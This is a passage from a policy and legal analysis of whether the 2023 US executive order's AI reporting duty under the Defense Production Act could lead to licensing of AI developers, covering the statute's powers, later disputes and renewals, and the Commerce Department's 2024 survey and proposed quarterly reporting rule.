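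In Volokh's sense, the critics are right if the order makes licensing materially more likely than it would be without the order. They can be right even if licensing never arrives, just as icy roads raise the risk of an accident on days when nobody crashes. If licensing does arrive, they can still be wrong, because something else, such as more dangerous models, might lead a government to license developers whether or not it had ever asked for reports.

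Nobody can observe p₀ and p₁, because the years after 2023 can't be rerun without the order. One can look for traces of a particular mechanism, such as a later rule that uses the reports or an official who cites them as a reason for the next step. The 2023 predictions imply five routes that could leave such traces.

**Commerce widens the reporting duty.** Volokh observes that people often ignore small changes, so a series of them can pass where one large change would have met resistance. For example, Commerce might lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, then ask for more detail, then ask for it earlier. By Ng's and Graham's argument about cheaper computing, even a fixed threshold would cover more developers over time. Training with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on a single H100 chip running at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 an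 hour, that would cost about $140 million. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $4 million after ten years, which many startups could afford.

For this route to end in licensing, officials would at some point have to add a power to refuse permission. That step matters most, but the public's tolerance for small changes would help least with it, because the new power would be conspicuous and different in kind from a reporting duty.

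**The register makes later control easier.** Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism fits the "stepping stone" remark best. One of his examples is gun registration, which can make confiscation easier because the police know where the guns are. In another, a city that has already paid for street cameras can add permanent recording or face recognition at little cost.

Suppose lawmakers will adopt licensing if they value its benefits above its cost. A register that reduces this cost changes their decision only if they value the benefits at more than the reduced cost but less than the original one. For example, if a register reduces the cost from 100 to 90, it changes the decision only for lawmakers who value the benefits between 90 and 100. Those who value them more would have adopted licensing anyway, and those who value them less still won't.

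A list of names would probably do little to help a regulator find the largest AI developers. There are millions of gun owners, and their guns are easy to hide, but in 2023 only a handful of companies could train a model near the reporting threshold, and they advertised their products. The AI commentator known as Roon remarked in Zvi's collection that the government can see a giant datacenter from space. Details of planned training runs would have been more useful, because satellite images don't show them.

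A reader of Zvi's post commented that the order gave later lawmakers ready-made concepts by writing "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into an official document. The commenter compared this to restaurant safety, where a new fire standard is easy to pass if the law already defines a restaurant, and much harder if legislators must first learn what one is. The definitions would remain useful without the register, because anyone can copy them from a revoked order. But they make every kind of AI law easier to write, including laws that require only reports, so their reuse would be weak evidence for licensing in particular.

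Thierer predicted that licensing would develop out of voluntary standards. NIST would write guidance on testing, companies would adopt it, and agencies would begin to treat it as the minimum for a responsible developer. Part of Volokh's explanation is that laws change attitudes, because people who have no firm view may take a rule's existence as a sign that its underlying principle is sound. After a few years of official testing guidance, a requirement to pass the tests might seem a natural extension.

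Volokh also describes a slippery slope that starts from poor enforcement. Some people would be content with no rule, but once a rule exists they dislike seeing companies flout it, so they support stronger measures. The reporting duty risked provoking this reaction. If a company reported a dangerous model and released it anyway, the public would probably ask why officials collected reports they could not act on. Such a scandal is probably the most plausible path from these reports to licensing, and few of the critics described it.

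**The order sets a precedent for presidential power.** Szabo feared that the order would expand the president's power over the economy. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government’s private sector regulation* cites a column in which James Rogan argued that agencies could not constitutionally use the order to regulate private companies. Chilson (2024) raised related legal objections in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Their concern implies a separate route to licensing. If companies comply and courts accept the use of the Defense Production Act to demand information, a later president may argue that the act also supports an order to stop training. Volokh notes that officials and judges often reason by analogy from what the law already allows, so an accepted use of power can help justify another.

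An executive order is easy to undo, however. Thierer noted in his testimony that another president can change such an order "with the stroke of a pen", and Sinofsky recalled Trump and Biden reversing their predecessors' orders on their first days in office. Repeal would end the reporting duties, but a president would still have used the Defense Production Act in this way, and that precedent could in principle still lead to licensing.

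**Congress builds on the scheme.** *The Batch* expected legislation to follow and welcomed it. Volokh offers two mechanisms for this route. A victory can give a movement momentum, because politicians and donors take it as a sign of strength. A new law can also shift political power by creating groups that gain from it, such as officials who administer the reports and large companies that have already paid for compliance. The pull-up-the-ladder argument depends on the second mechanism, since established companies that already comply with the reporting duties might back licenses that would keep newcomers out.

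Both mechanisms can also have the opposite effect, because a first step that mobilizes opponents can make the second less likely. The order prompted an open letter from venture capitalists, startup founders and academics. Casado told the Press Herald that most AI engineers and entrepreneurs had been watching the debate over regulation from a distance, and that the order showed them rules could come sooner than expected. Suhail, the founder of the AI company Playground, offered at least $100,000 toward a lawsuit against any agency that tried to carry out the order. If Andreessen's account of his motives is right, fear of tighter control also helped win a wealthy backer for the candidate who promised to revoke the order.

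The table lists what would count for or against each route. Widening or copying the reporting duty would, by itself, support only the part of a route that leads to more reporting.

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce widens the duty | Commerce lowers the threshold or demands more, then adds a power to refuse training or release | Commerce raises the threshold, leaves the duty unchanged or never completes its rule |
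| The register lowers costs | A licensing scheme uses the reports to find its licensees or decide whom to refuse | Officials build a scheme from other information, or the register goes unused |
| Voluntary standards harden | An agency makes passing NIST's tests a condition of release | The tests stay optional, or matter only to companies selling to the government |
| Presidential precedent | Officials cite the 2023 duty as authority for blocking a model | A court rejects the claim, or officials who block a model rely on a different power |
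| Congress builds on the order | A licensing law borrows from the order and its sponsors credit the reports | Congress requires only reports, or revives a licensing plan older than the order |

Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework seven weeks before Biden signed the order. A bill based on that framework would therefore not show that the order's required reports had led to it, even if the senators introduced it after the signing.

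### Whether to resist at the first step

Someone who has no quarrel with reporting but opposes licensing can still have good reason to oppose reporting. Suppose the reports are worth b to this person, licensing would do harm L, and the reporting duty raises the probability of licensing by p₁ − p₀. It then makes sense to oppose the reports if

(p₁ − p₀) × L > b

For example, suppose the benefit of the reports is 3 units and the harm from licensing is 100. If reporting raises the chance of licensing by five percentage points, the expected harm is 5, which is more than the benefit. If it raises the chance by one point, the expected harm is 1, and the reports are worth having.

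The case for fighting early is strongest when later steps are harder to fight. Nabeel Qureshi wrote in reply to Zvi that regulations usually start out reasonable and then work as "a one-way ratchet". His example was institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects and which many researchers consider far more obstructive than their founders intended. Maxwell Tabarrok mocked the idea that a law calling only for reports can't be burdensome. On this view, opponents have the most leverage before an agency has staff, procedures and a constituency to defend. A commenter on Zvi's post who did not share the critics' aims called their alarm "commendably wise, given their worldviews", because they had seen an early sign of a threat and acted at once.

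Zvi replied that almost any government inquiry could lead to a rule, so a person who opposes every first step on this ground ends up opposing even the collection of facts. "If you react this way to every single proposed action ever", he wrote, the reaction "isn't information". He also complained that critics offered no alternative except doing nothing indefinitely. This is a fair answer to those who treated the slippery slope as self-evident, but it doesn't answer someone who names a mechanism and gives a reason to think it is strong in this case, as Volokh's analysis requires.

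Waiting to write rules is also risky. Platformer reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that week that he did not want to be writing rules "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". Without reports, a government would know less in an emergency and might choose a cruder control than it otherwise would. In that case the reporting duty could make licensing less likely, by showing officials that the largest models were safer than they had feared or by giving them a milder measure to rely on. The critics of 2023 seldom considered this possibility.

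As a middle course, a legislature can accept a reporting duty but make licensing harder to add later, for example by giving the duty an expiry date or forbidding officials to use the reports as grounds for blocking a release. Volokh makes a similar point about constitutional rights, arguing that gun owners who trusted the courts to prevent confiscation would have less reason to resist registration. The order contained no such barrier. Its supporters could point out that it conferred no licensing power, but they could not promise that a later president or Congress would never create one.

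## Whether existing law allowed reports to become permissions

Congress could have created AI licensing by passing a statute, but a president acting alone needed authority from an existing law. The first candidate was the Defense Production Act, which Executive Order 14110 cited as the authority for its reporting duty.

### What the act contains

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed for defense from private industry. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the act's seven original parts, called titles, expire in 1953. Those titles had given the government powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. The requisition power might have helped a president take a dangerous model from a company,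 but it had expired 70 years before Biden signed the order.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, describes the three titles that remain:

- Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators.
- Title III lets the president pay for productive capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives a recent example, a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.
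- Title VII contains definitions and assorted other powers. One of them is section 705, the power to obtain information.

All of these powers serve "national defense", a term that Congress has widened several times. Mehra (2025) traces the changes in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center. In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

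Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The president has wide discretion over what to ask, but the information must help to enforce or administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of what American industry can supply for defense. Biden's order never mentioned section 705 by number, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted it in the proposed reporting rule published in the Federal Register in September 2024. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, BIS normally uses the power to survey industries that matter to the military, and had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

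### The dispute over section 705

Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the act could not support the reporting duty, mainly because the act's purpose is to get things produced. The government usually uses surveys under section 705 to decide where to spend Title III money, but the order funded no AI production and, in his view, discouraged it by burdening the largest models. The order also required companies that might have no government contract to hand over confidential documents on an "ongoing" basis. He added that lawmaking belongs to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it, and that the act is an emergency power but there was no emergency.

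The argument about emergencies is the weakest of the three. Section 705 doesn't require an emergency, and the act's wording, which Mehra quotes, refers to defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The Institute for Law & AI called this objection "legally dubious", along with the claim that the act covers production and never restriction. The constitutional argument depends on that claim about production, because if Congress gave the president this power in 1950, using it takes nothing from Congress.

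Mehra treated the question of purpose more carefully. She conceded that the broad language of section 705 would seem to cover reports from AI developers. But the reports must serve the act's purpose, which is to ensure that critical goods are available for defense. She proposed a test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court case about an order that President Bill Clinton issued under another broadly worded law. The government would have to show a clear "nexus", or connection, between the reports and the purposes of the statute. Mehra thought Biden's order failed this test because it rested on worries about fraud, bias and lost jobs. She suspected that the reports were "more oriented toward informing future regulatory frameworks". If she was right, that aim weakened the legal basis for the reporting duty and made the critics' prediction of licensing more plausible.

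However, the passages she quotes about fraud, bias and the labeling of AI content come from the order's general statements of purpose. The reporting duty in Section 4.2 covered subjects much closer to national defense: biological weapons, software flaws, and the security of training runs and model weights.

BIS made the connection explicit in the proposed rule, six months after Chilson testified. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to make their equipment more accurate, that makers of satellites and radar used it to filter out noise, and that cybersecurity companies used it to catch attacks faster. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could improve all these products. It added that other countries were building such models into their own defenses, so American defense companies had to be able to do the same.

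Each kind of report therefore had a purpose under the act. A count of developers and computing clusters would show whether the government needed to stimulate production. Test results would show which models were reliable enough for military equipment. Details of security measures would show which models an enemy could disable or manipulate. Tests of whether models could help with weapons or hacking would show what the defense industry might have to guard against.

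This answers Chilson's complaint that the order identified no threat to the supply of anything. The argument's weakness is that Commerce could also use it to require permanent reports from the steel, electricity and ordinary software industries, since defense companies depend on those too. BIS wrote that it needed "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". Past surveys had been snapshots, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and a semipermanent system was unusual. The memorandum also notes that when the act came up for renewal in 1992, President George H. W. Bush thought collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Bush's remark doesn't bind a court, but it suggests that even a single peacetime survey was once controversial.

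A one-time survey of AI developers therefore had a firm legal basis. A continuing duty to report was easier to challenge, though probably defensible. Even Mehra thought a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order named specific foreign threats and tied the disclosures to concrete defense needs. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order six months later, so the courts never settled the question.

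### Refusing permission under section 705 or Title I

Even a lawful reporting duty would not have given officials the power to refuse permission. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed eleven groups of existing laws to see whether the government could track and license AI chips and the training and release of advanced models without new legislation. It concluded that the government could not, even though the review deliberately included far-fetched possibilities, but it found that several laws could supply parts of a licensing system.

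Section 705 lets officials demand documents, inspect a datacenter or question an executive under oath, but it gives them no power to forbid what they find.

The penalties are also those of a reporting law, because they punish withholding information and leave training or releasing the model legal. The Congressional Research Service gives the maximum fine as $10,000, which is trivial beside a training run that costs more than $100 million. The statute also allows up to a year in prison, which executives would take more seriously.

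Title I comes closer to licensing. Its priorities power lets the government require companies to fill its rated orders before others, and its allocations power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to use these powers as a partial license. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet requirements set by BIS, or order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models.

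Suppose a developer needs 100,000 new chips for its next model. Under the first scheme, Commerce would take charge of the year's supply and reserve it for companies that pass a safety review. The review would work much like a license, because a developer that failed it could not buy the chips and so could not train the model, even though no rule made the training itself illegal.

But Title I has a condition that fits this plan badly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. AI chips might qualify in a bad enough shortage. The president would have to find that the military can't get enough chips, though, while a license would be meant to stop a civilian company from doing something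 dangerous with them. Title I would be even less useful for blocking the release of a finished model. Anyone who has the weights can easily copy them, so it is hard to see how they could be scarce.

There is also no modern precedent. The Institute for Law & AI found that no president had used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War. During the pandemic, officials relied on the priorities power to get more masks and ventilators made. The memorandum calls its own licensing scheme "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. In 2023, Samuel Hammond expected the government to use the act to block a dangerous model or have it deleted, but the text offers little support for this. Charles Blanchard's view that it "would be a stretch" has better support.

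Title VII does contain one power to prohibit private activity. As Mehra notes, it lets the president block foreign investments that threaten national security. A president could use it to stop a foreign takeover of an AI developer, but not to stop an American-owned developer from training or releasing a model.

Most of the act's other tools work only on companies that agree to them. The government could attach safety conditions to Title III subsidies or other federal contracts, and forbid a contractor to publish a large model until reviewers had approved it. The Institute for Law & AI considers this effectively a licensing requirement, but one that a company can avoid by declining the money. The act also protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Developers could use such an agreement to submit to common safety standards, an arrangement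 the memorandum calls a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime".

### Emergency powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for economic sanctions, gives the president a much broader power. After declaring an emergency, a president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. Biden's order relied on the act for the customer-identification rule for cloud companies. The Institute for Law & AI thought the act might also support a partial license, under which the government could require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, or impose safety measures on foreign companies that want to sell a model in the United States.

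However, the law applies only if the emergency originates at least substantially outside the country and the transaction has a foreign party, so it doesn't cover an American company that trains a model in Texas and sells it to Americans. The law also exempts "information" and "informational materials", and lawyers don't know whether that includes model weights.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is a more unusual possibility. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or seize devices that emit certain radio frequencies and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Datacenter computers arguably fit this description, but no president has ever used the provision. In 2026 Lawfare, a national security law publication, wrote that both statutes could "be dismissed fairly easily" as grounds for mandatory vetting of AI models.

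Export control is different because it is already a licensing system. BIS can require a license for a particular export by sending the company a letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. NVIDIA received such a letter on August 26, 2022, about sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The rules also count showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A control on unpublished weights could therefore complicate domestic training for a company with foreign researchers, although its American staff could continue without a license.

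The export rules generally exempt publicly available software, including most open-weight models. If BIS closed that gap by requiring a license before a developer posts weights online, it would in effect be licensing publication inside the United States, which would run into the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, on the ground that source code can be protected speech. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government would have a better case with weights, because they control what a computer does and humans can't read them, but it stresses that the law is uncertain. The license requirement that Commerce put on some model weights in January 2025 applied to exports of unpublished weights.

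The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has reached settlements under which companies deleted models built on illegally collected data. The Institute for Law & AI thought a series of such cases could produce "something resembling a licensing regime". That regime would be patchy, because the agency has to bring a case against each company and persuade a court that careless development is unfair to consumers.

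### What a president might try anyway

A president needs legal authority to require licenses for AI models. None of these statutes forbids such licensing, but existing law appears to give a president no authority to impose it on ordinary training and release inside the United States. A president might still claim that authority and issue an order. The order would then stand until a court blocked it, and the company might comply before that happened.

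The courts might well block an attempt to turn the reporting duty into a licensing requirement, as the steel seizure case suggests. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Mehra also points to the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political importance in vague statutory language. She raises it against the reporting duty, but concedes that judges have usually applied it to agencies' regulations, not executive orders. The doctrine would be a much stronger objection to licensing, because sending in test results is a modest burden, while one would expect Congress to say plainly if it were granting a power to decide which AI models may exist.

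A president who could point to a foreign threat would be more likely to win in court. Mehra notes that the Supreme Court was especially deferential on national security in 2018, when it upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries. An order to hold back one model for a month because a hostile state was about to steal it would be easier to defend than a permanent licensing office.

Presidents of both parties have stretched the Defense Production Act. In 2020 Trump used it to keep meat-processing plants open, and in 2022 Biden used it to speed up the production of baby formula. Mehra believes that both went beyond the statute, but both were trying to increase production. A president can therefore be somewhat confident about using the act loosely for that purpose, but much less confident about using it to stop a company from making or selling a product.

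An unlawful order could still do harm. AI companies compete over leads of a few months, so a delay of several weeks could hurt a company even if it won in court. A developer that depends on government contracts and export licenses might prefer not to sue at all. Some supporters of regulation wanted officials to explore these powers. In 2024 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed that the White House consider using the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers to address AI. The critics had reason to expect ambitious readings of old statutes, but less reason to think that the reporting duty made those readings more persuasive, since a court would look in the statute for the power to forbid, and section 705 doesn't contain it.

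### The threat against Anthropic in February 2026

An administration did threaten to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company in 2026, though for a different purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was refusing to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that if the company refused, officials might declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the act to use its software anyway.

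Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer "depends on what the government is actually demanding" and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". An order to supply the existing Claude service to the Pentagon ahead of other customers would look like a traditional use of Title I, but an order to retrain the model or remove its safeguards would require a product that Anthropic doesn't make, which is harder to describe as giving the government priority.

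This would not have been licensing in either case, because Hegseth wanted to force Anthropic to supply a model, and a licensing authority can stop a company from supplying one. Carrying out the threat would not have required Anthropic to get permission to train Claude or release it to the public.

By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea. It chose instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban its products across the government, according to Lawfare, which argued that the designation went beyond the relevant statute. These were serious penalties for a company that sells to the government, but they did not require Anthropic to get the government's approval before selling to anyone else.

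Chilson warned in 2024 that the reporting duty would create a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own. The dispute with Anthropic only weakly supports his warning, because Title I of the Defense Production Act dates from 1950 and Hegseth could have made the same threat even if Biden had never required developers to report. The episode does show that officials will threaten to use the act in a dispute with an AI company, and that fear of a legal challenge may not deter them.

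The threat also angered Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quoted their warning that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. The senators had some leverage because the act was due to expire that September.

### Renewals and proposed changes, 2025–2026

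Biden's order set no end date for the reporting duty, but most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. It missed the deadline of September 30, 2025, and the act lapsed until November, when a new law extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Section 705, the legal basis for the reports, is not among the few provisions that continue without renewal. Had Trump left the order in place, the reporting duty would have had no legal basis for several weeks that autumn.

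In December 2025 the annual defense act extended the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On April 15, 2026, seven weeks after the senators' warning, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to 2031. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

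The bill would change the two most relevant powers. A president could use Title I priorities only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would be a modest limit, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The maximum fine for withholding information under section 705 would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. The bill's main provision on AI would create a subcommittee on emerging technology inside the interagency committee that coordinates the act. The subcommittee would study how AI and five other fields, including biotechnology and semiconductors, affect national defense, but it would have no power to approve or reject a model.

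In June, Davidson and Hill each submitted an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Davidson proposed adding the whole bill to the next defense act, while Hill proposed adding only the extension to 2031. As the September deadline approached, lawmakers put a much shorter extension into a stopgap spending bill. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, and Trump signed the spending bill on September 2. In the text Congress printed in its record, the only sentence on the Defense Production Act replaces September 30 with December 11, 2026.

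## How the reporting duty was carried out in 2024

The order gave the Commerce Department until January 28, 2024 to require the first reports, and BIS did so two days early. It began with a questionnaire, since section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government survey an industry without writing a regulation first. In September it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Meanwhile another Commerce agency was considering whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights, a question much closer to licensing.

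### The January survey

On January 26, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the plan the same day at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The answers would cover safety testing and some of AI companies' most sensitive projects, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that companies would have 30 days to reply, and that Raimondo would see a refusal as "a red flag". By the following Monday, the White House was telling reporters that developers "now must share this information", according to Fox News.

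The best clues to what BIS asked come from a later complaint by the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members. SIIA (2024) asked BIS to let companies explain which safeguards they used, "rather than focusing on the concept of a 'pause'" in development or deployment. It also wanted the questions to reflect the limited role of outside evaluators, who usually can't determine whether a model is suitable for release, and warned that the survey's performance benchmarks were imperfect and would soon go out of date. BIS had apparently asked companies when they would pause work on a model, and who outside the company had a say in releasing it. A licensing office would want the same information, but BIS had no power to decide for the companies whether to pause or release a model.

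At least some companies reported to the Department of Commerce. On the order's first anniversary, The White House (2024) announced that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats this almost word for word. Neither announcement names a company, gives the number of replies or describes any action officials took in response.

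The law explains much of this silence. Section 705 prohibits officials from publishing confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. The public therefore couldn't tell whether a company had reported an alarming test result, or whether the government had acted on it. The secrecy also made it less likely that a scandal over a dangerous model would lead to licensing, because voters would hear about such a report only if somebody leaked it.

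The survey's only recorded use was as a trial run. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes it as a "pilot survey" for the rule that followed. Under that rule, companies that had answered the survey in full would have had to report only additions and changes.

### From one survey to quarterly reports

BIS released the proposed rule on September 9, published it two days later and took comments until October 11. It had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the rule never took effect. Still, the draft is the most detailed evidence of how the agency wanted to use its mandate.

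The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to companies and other organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same would have applied to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

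Notices would be due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. The company would then have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one, and could ask for more time to clarify. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing to BIS.

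Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the reporting threshold. Its cluster has a maximum speed slightly under 10^20 operations per second, so the cluster itself doesn't have to be reported. At 40 percent of that speed, training takes about 5 million seconds, or 58 days. In the calendar below, the notice dates and time limits come from the proposed rule, but the dates of BIS's letters and the company's plans are invented.

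| Date | Event | Deadline for the company |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | The developer notifies BIS of a training run planned for May | |
| January 22 | BIS sends its questions | February 21 |
| March 3 | BIS finds the answers incomplete | March 17 |
| March 24 | BIS asks for a clarification | March 31 |
| April 15 | The developer sends its second notice, because the run is still ahead | |
| April 22 | BIS asks what has changed | May 22 |
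| May 1 | Training begins | |
| June 28 | Training ends | |
| July 15 | The developer reports the run in its third notice | |
| July 22 | BIS asks for the safety test results, among other things | August 21 |
| September 10 | The developer releases the model | |
| October 15 | The developer has nothing to report and confirms this for the first time | |

If the company plans no other large run, it sends its seventh and last confirmation on April 15 of the third year. A leading developer would probably never send a last confirmation, because it trains one large model after another.

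Training starts on May 1 even though BIS is still waiting for the second set of answers. This would have been lawful because the proposed rule contained no waiting period. BIS could have kept returning incomplete answers, 14 days at a time, without delaying the run. The company also would not have had to wait for officials to read the test results before releasing the model. It could have released the model on August 1 and sent the results 20 days later.

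BIS might not have heard of a training run until it was over. If the same developer had made its plans on April 20, just after a notice date, its next notice would have been due on July 15, more than two weeks after training ended. A system for approving or stopping training runs could hardly work on that schedule, but it suits an agency that wants regular information about an industry, which is how BIS officials described their purpose. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge, said the reports would help the government "understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

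BIS said in its press release that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". But the proposed rule set no such standards, and BIS would have needed some other power to enforce any.

### Had the duty grown?

Several critics, and the law firm Covington (2023), had pointed out that Commerce could use its discretion over the technical conditions to widen the duty. The proposed rule was BIS's first public chance to do so, but it widened the duty in some ways and narrowed it in others.

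| Feature | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | None |
| Models that trigger a notice | Potential dual-use foundation models | Any AI model above the threshold | Possibly wider |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey | Narrower for now |
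| Speed of links within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second | Narrower |
| Location of a cluster | A single datacenter | No such condition | Possibly wider |
| Cluster speed | Sparsity not mentioned | Counted without sparsity | Clearer, and narrower for some owners |
| Subjects of the questions | A fixed list | A longer list, to which BIS could add | Wider |
| Power to refuse training or release | None | None | None |

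The higher link speed would have excluded clusters of any size with 200-gigabit connections. Leaving sparsity out of the count settled one doubt about the order, which had left unclear whether an owner of 30,000 H100 chips had to report them. Without sparsity, it takes at least 50,000 to reach 10^20 operations per second, so that owner was now clearly below the threshold. An owner of 60,000 still could not be sure, because BIS, like the order, did not specify a number format.

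Dropping the words about a single datacenter might have extended the reporting duty to more clusters. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each, joined by a very fast link, would each perform about 6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Under the order, neither would have to be reported, because each is below the threshold of 10^20. Under the proposed rule, they could count as one cluster with 1.2 × 10^20. Companies were starting to spread training over several buildings, so BIS may have been closing a loophole, but it did not explain the change.

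BIS wrote in its introduction that the requirements were meant for dual-use foundation models, but the operative text covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A weather-forecasting model trained with that much compute would still have required a notice, though it would probably not meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. This would have mattered little in practice, because hardly anyone was likely to use that much compute on a specialized system.

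The most important expansion was in the questions BIS would ask. They had to cover the training, weights and red-team tests that the order had listed, plus other information about safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raise national security concerns. BIS attributed all four subjects to the order, although the fourth was new. It then added that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Section 705 covers only information that serves the Defense Production Act, but within that limit BIS could have asked for much more each quarter without amending the rule. This clause would have made it easy for the reporting duties to grow heavier over time, as the critics had predicted.

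BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that all or virtually all existing models had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. It expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, but said that later updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities", so it was apparently considering raising the thresholds. Andrew Ng and the startup group Engine had feared that cheaper computing would gradually bring small companies under the rules. Higher thresholds could counter that trend, but BIS did not commit to them.

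BIS estimated the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report, which is about two weeks of work for one employee.

### What the commenters wanted

Industry groups thought the estimate was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and said each report would need work from the engineers who run the clusters, the teams that build and test models, the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers. Its *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) therefore recommends annual reports. SIIA and another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked for reports once or twice a year. CCIA (2024) also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions, and a short confirmation in place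 of a full report when a cluster simply stayed in use.

The three associations' complaints were about paperwork. They did not ask BIS to drop the reports, and their comments do not mention licensing. Bullock (2024) reviewed the comments for the Institute for Law & AI in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* and found that the developers took a similar position. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to answer and clearer definitions, and OpenAI made similar requests. None of the leading developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting itself.

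OpenAI asked BIS to use the information for the "sole purpose" of ensuring and verifying that safe, reliable and effective AI remains available. Limiting how officials may use reports could make a later step toward licensing harder. But this limit would have been weak, because an official who wanted to block a dangerous model could say that doing so was necessary to ensure that AI was safe.

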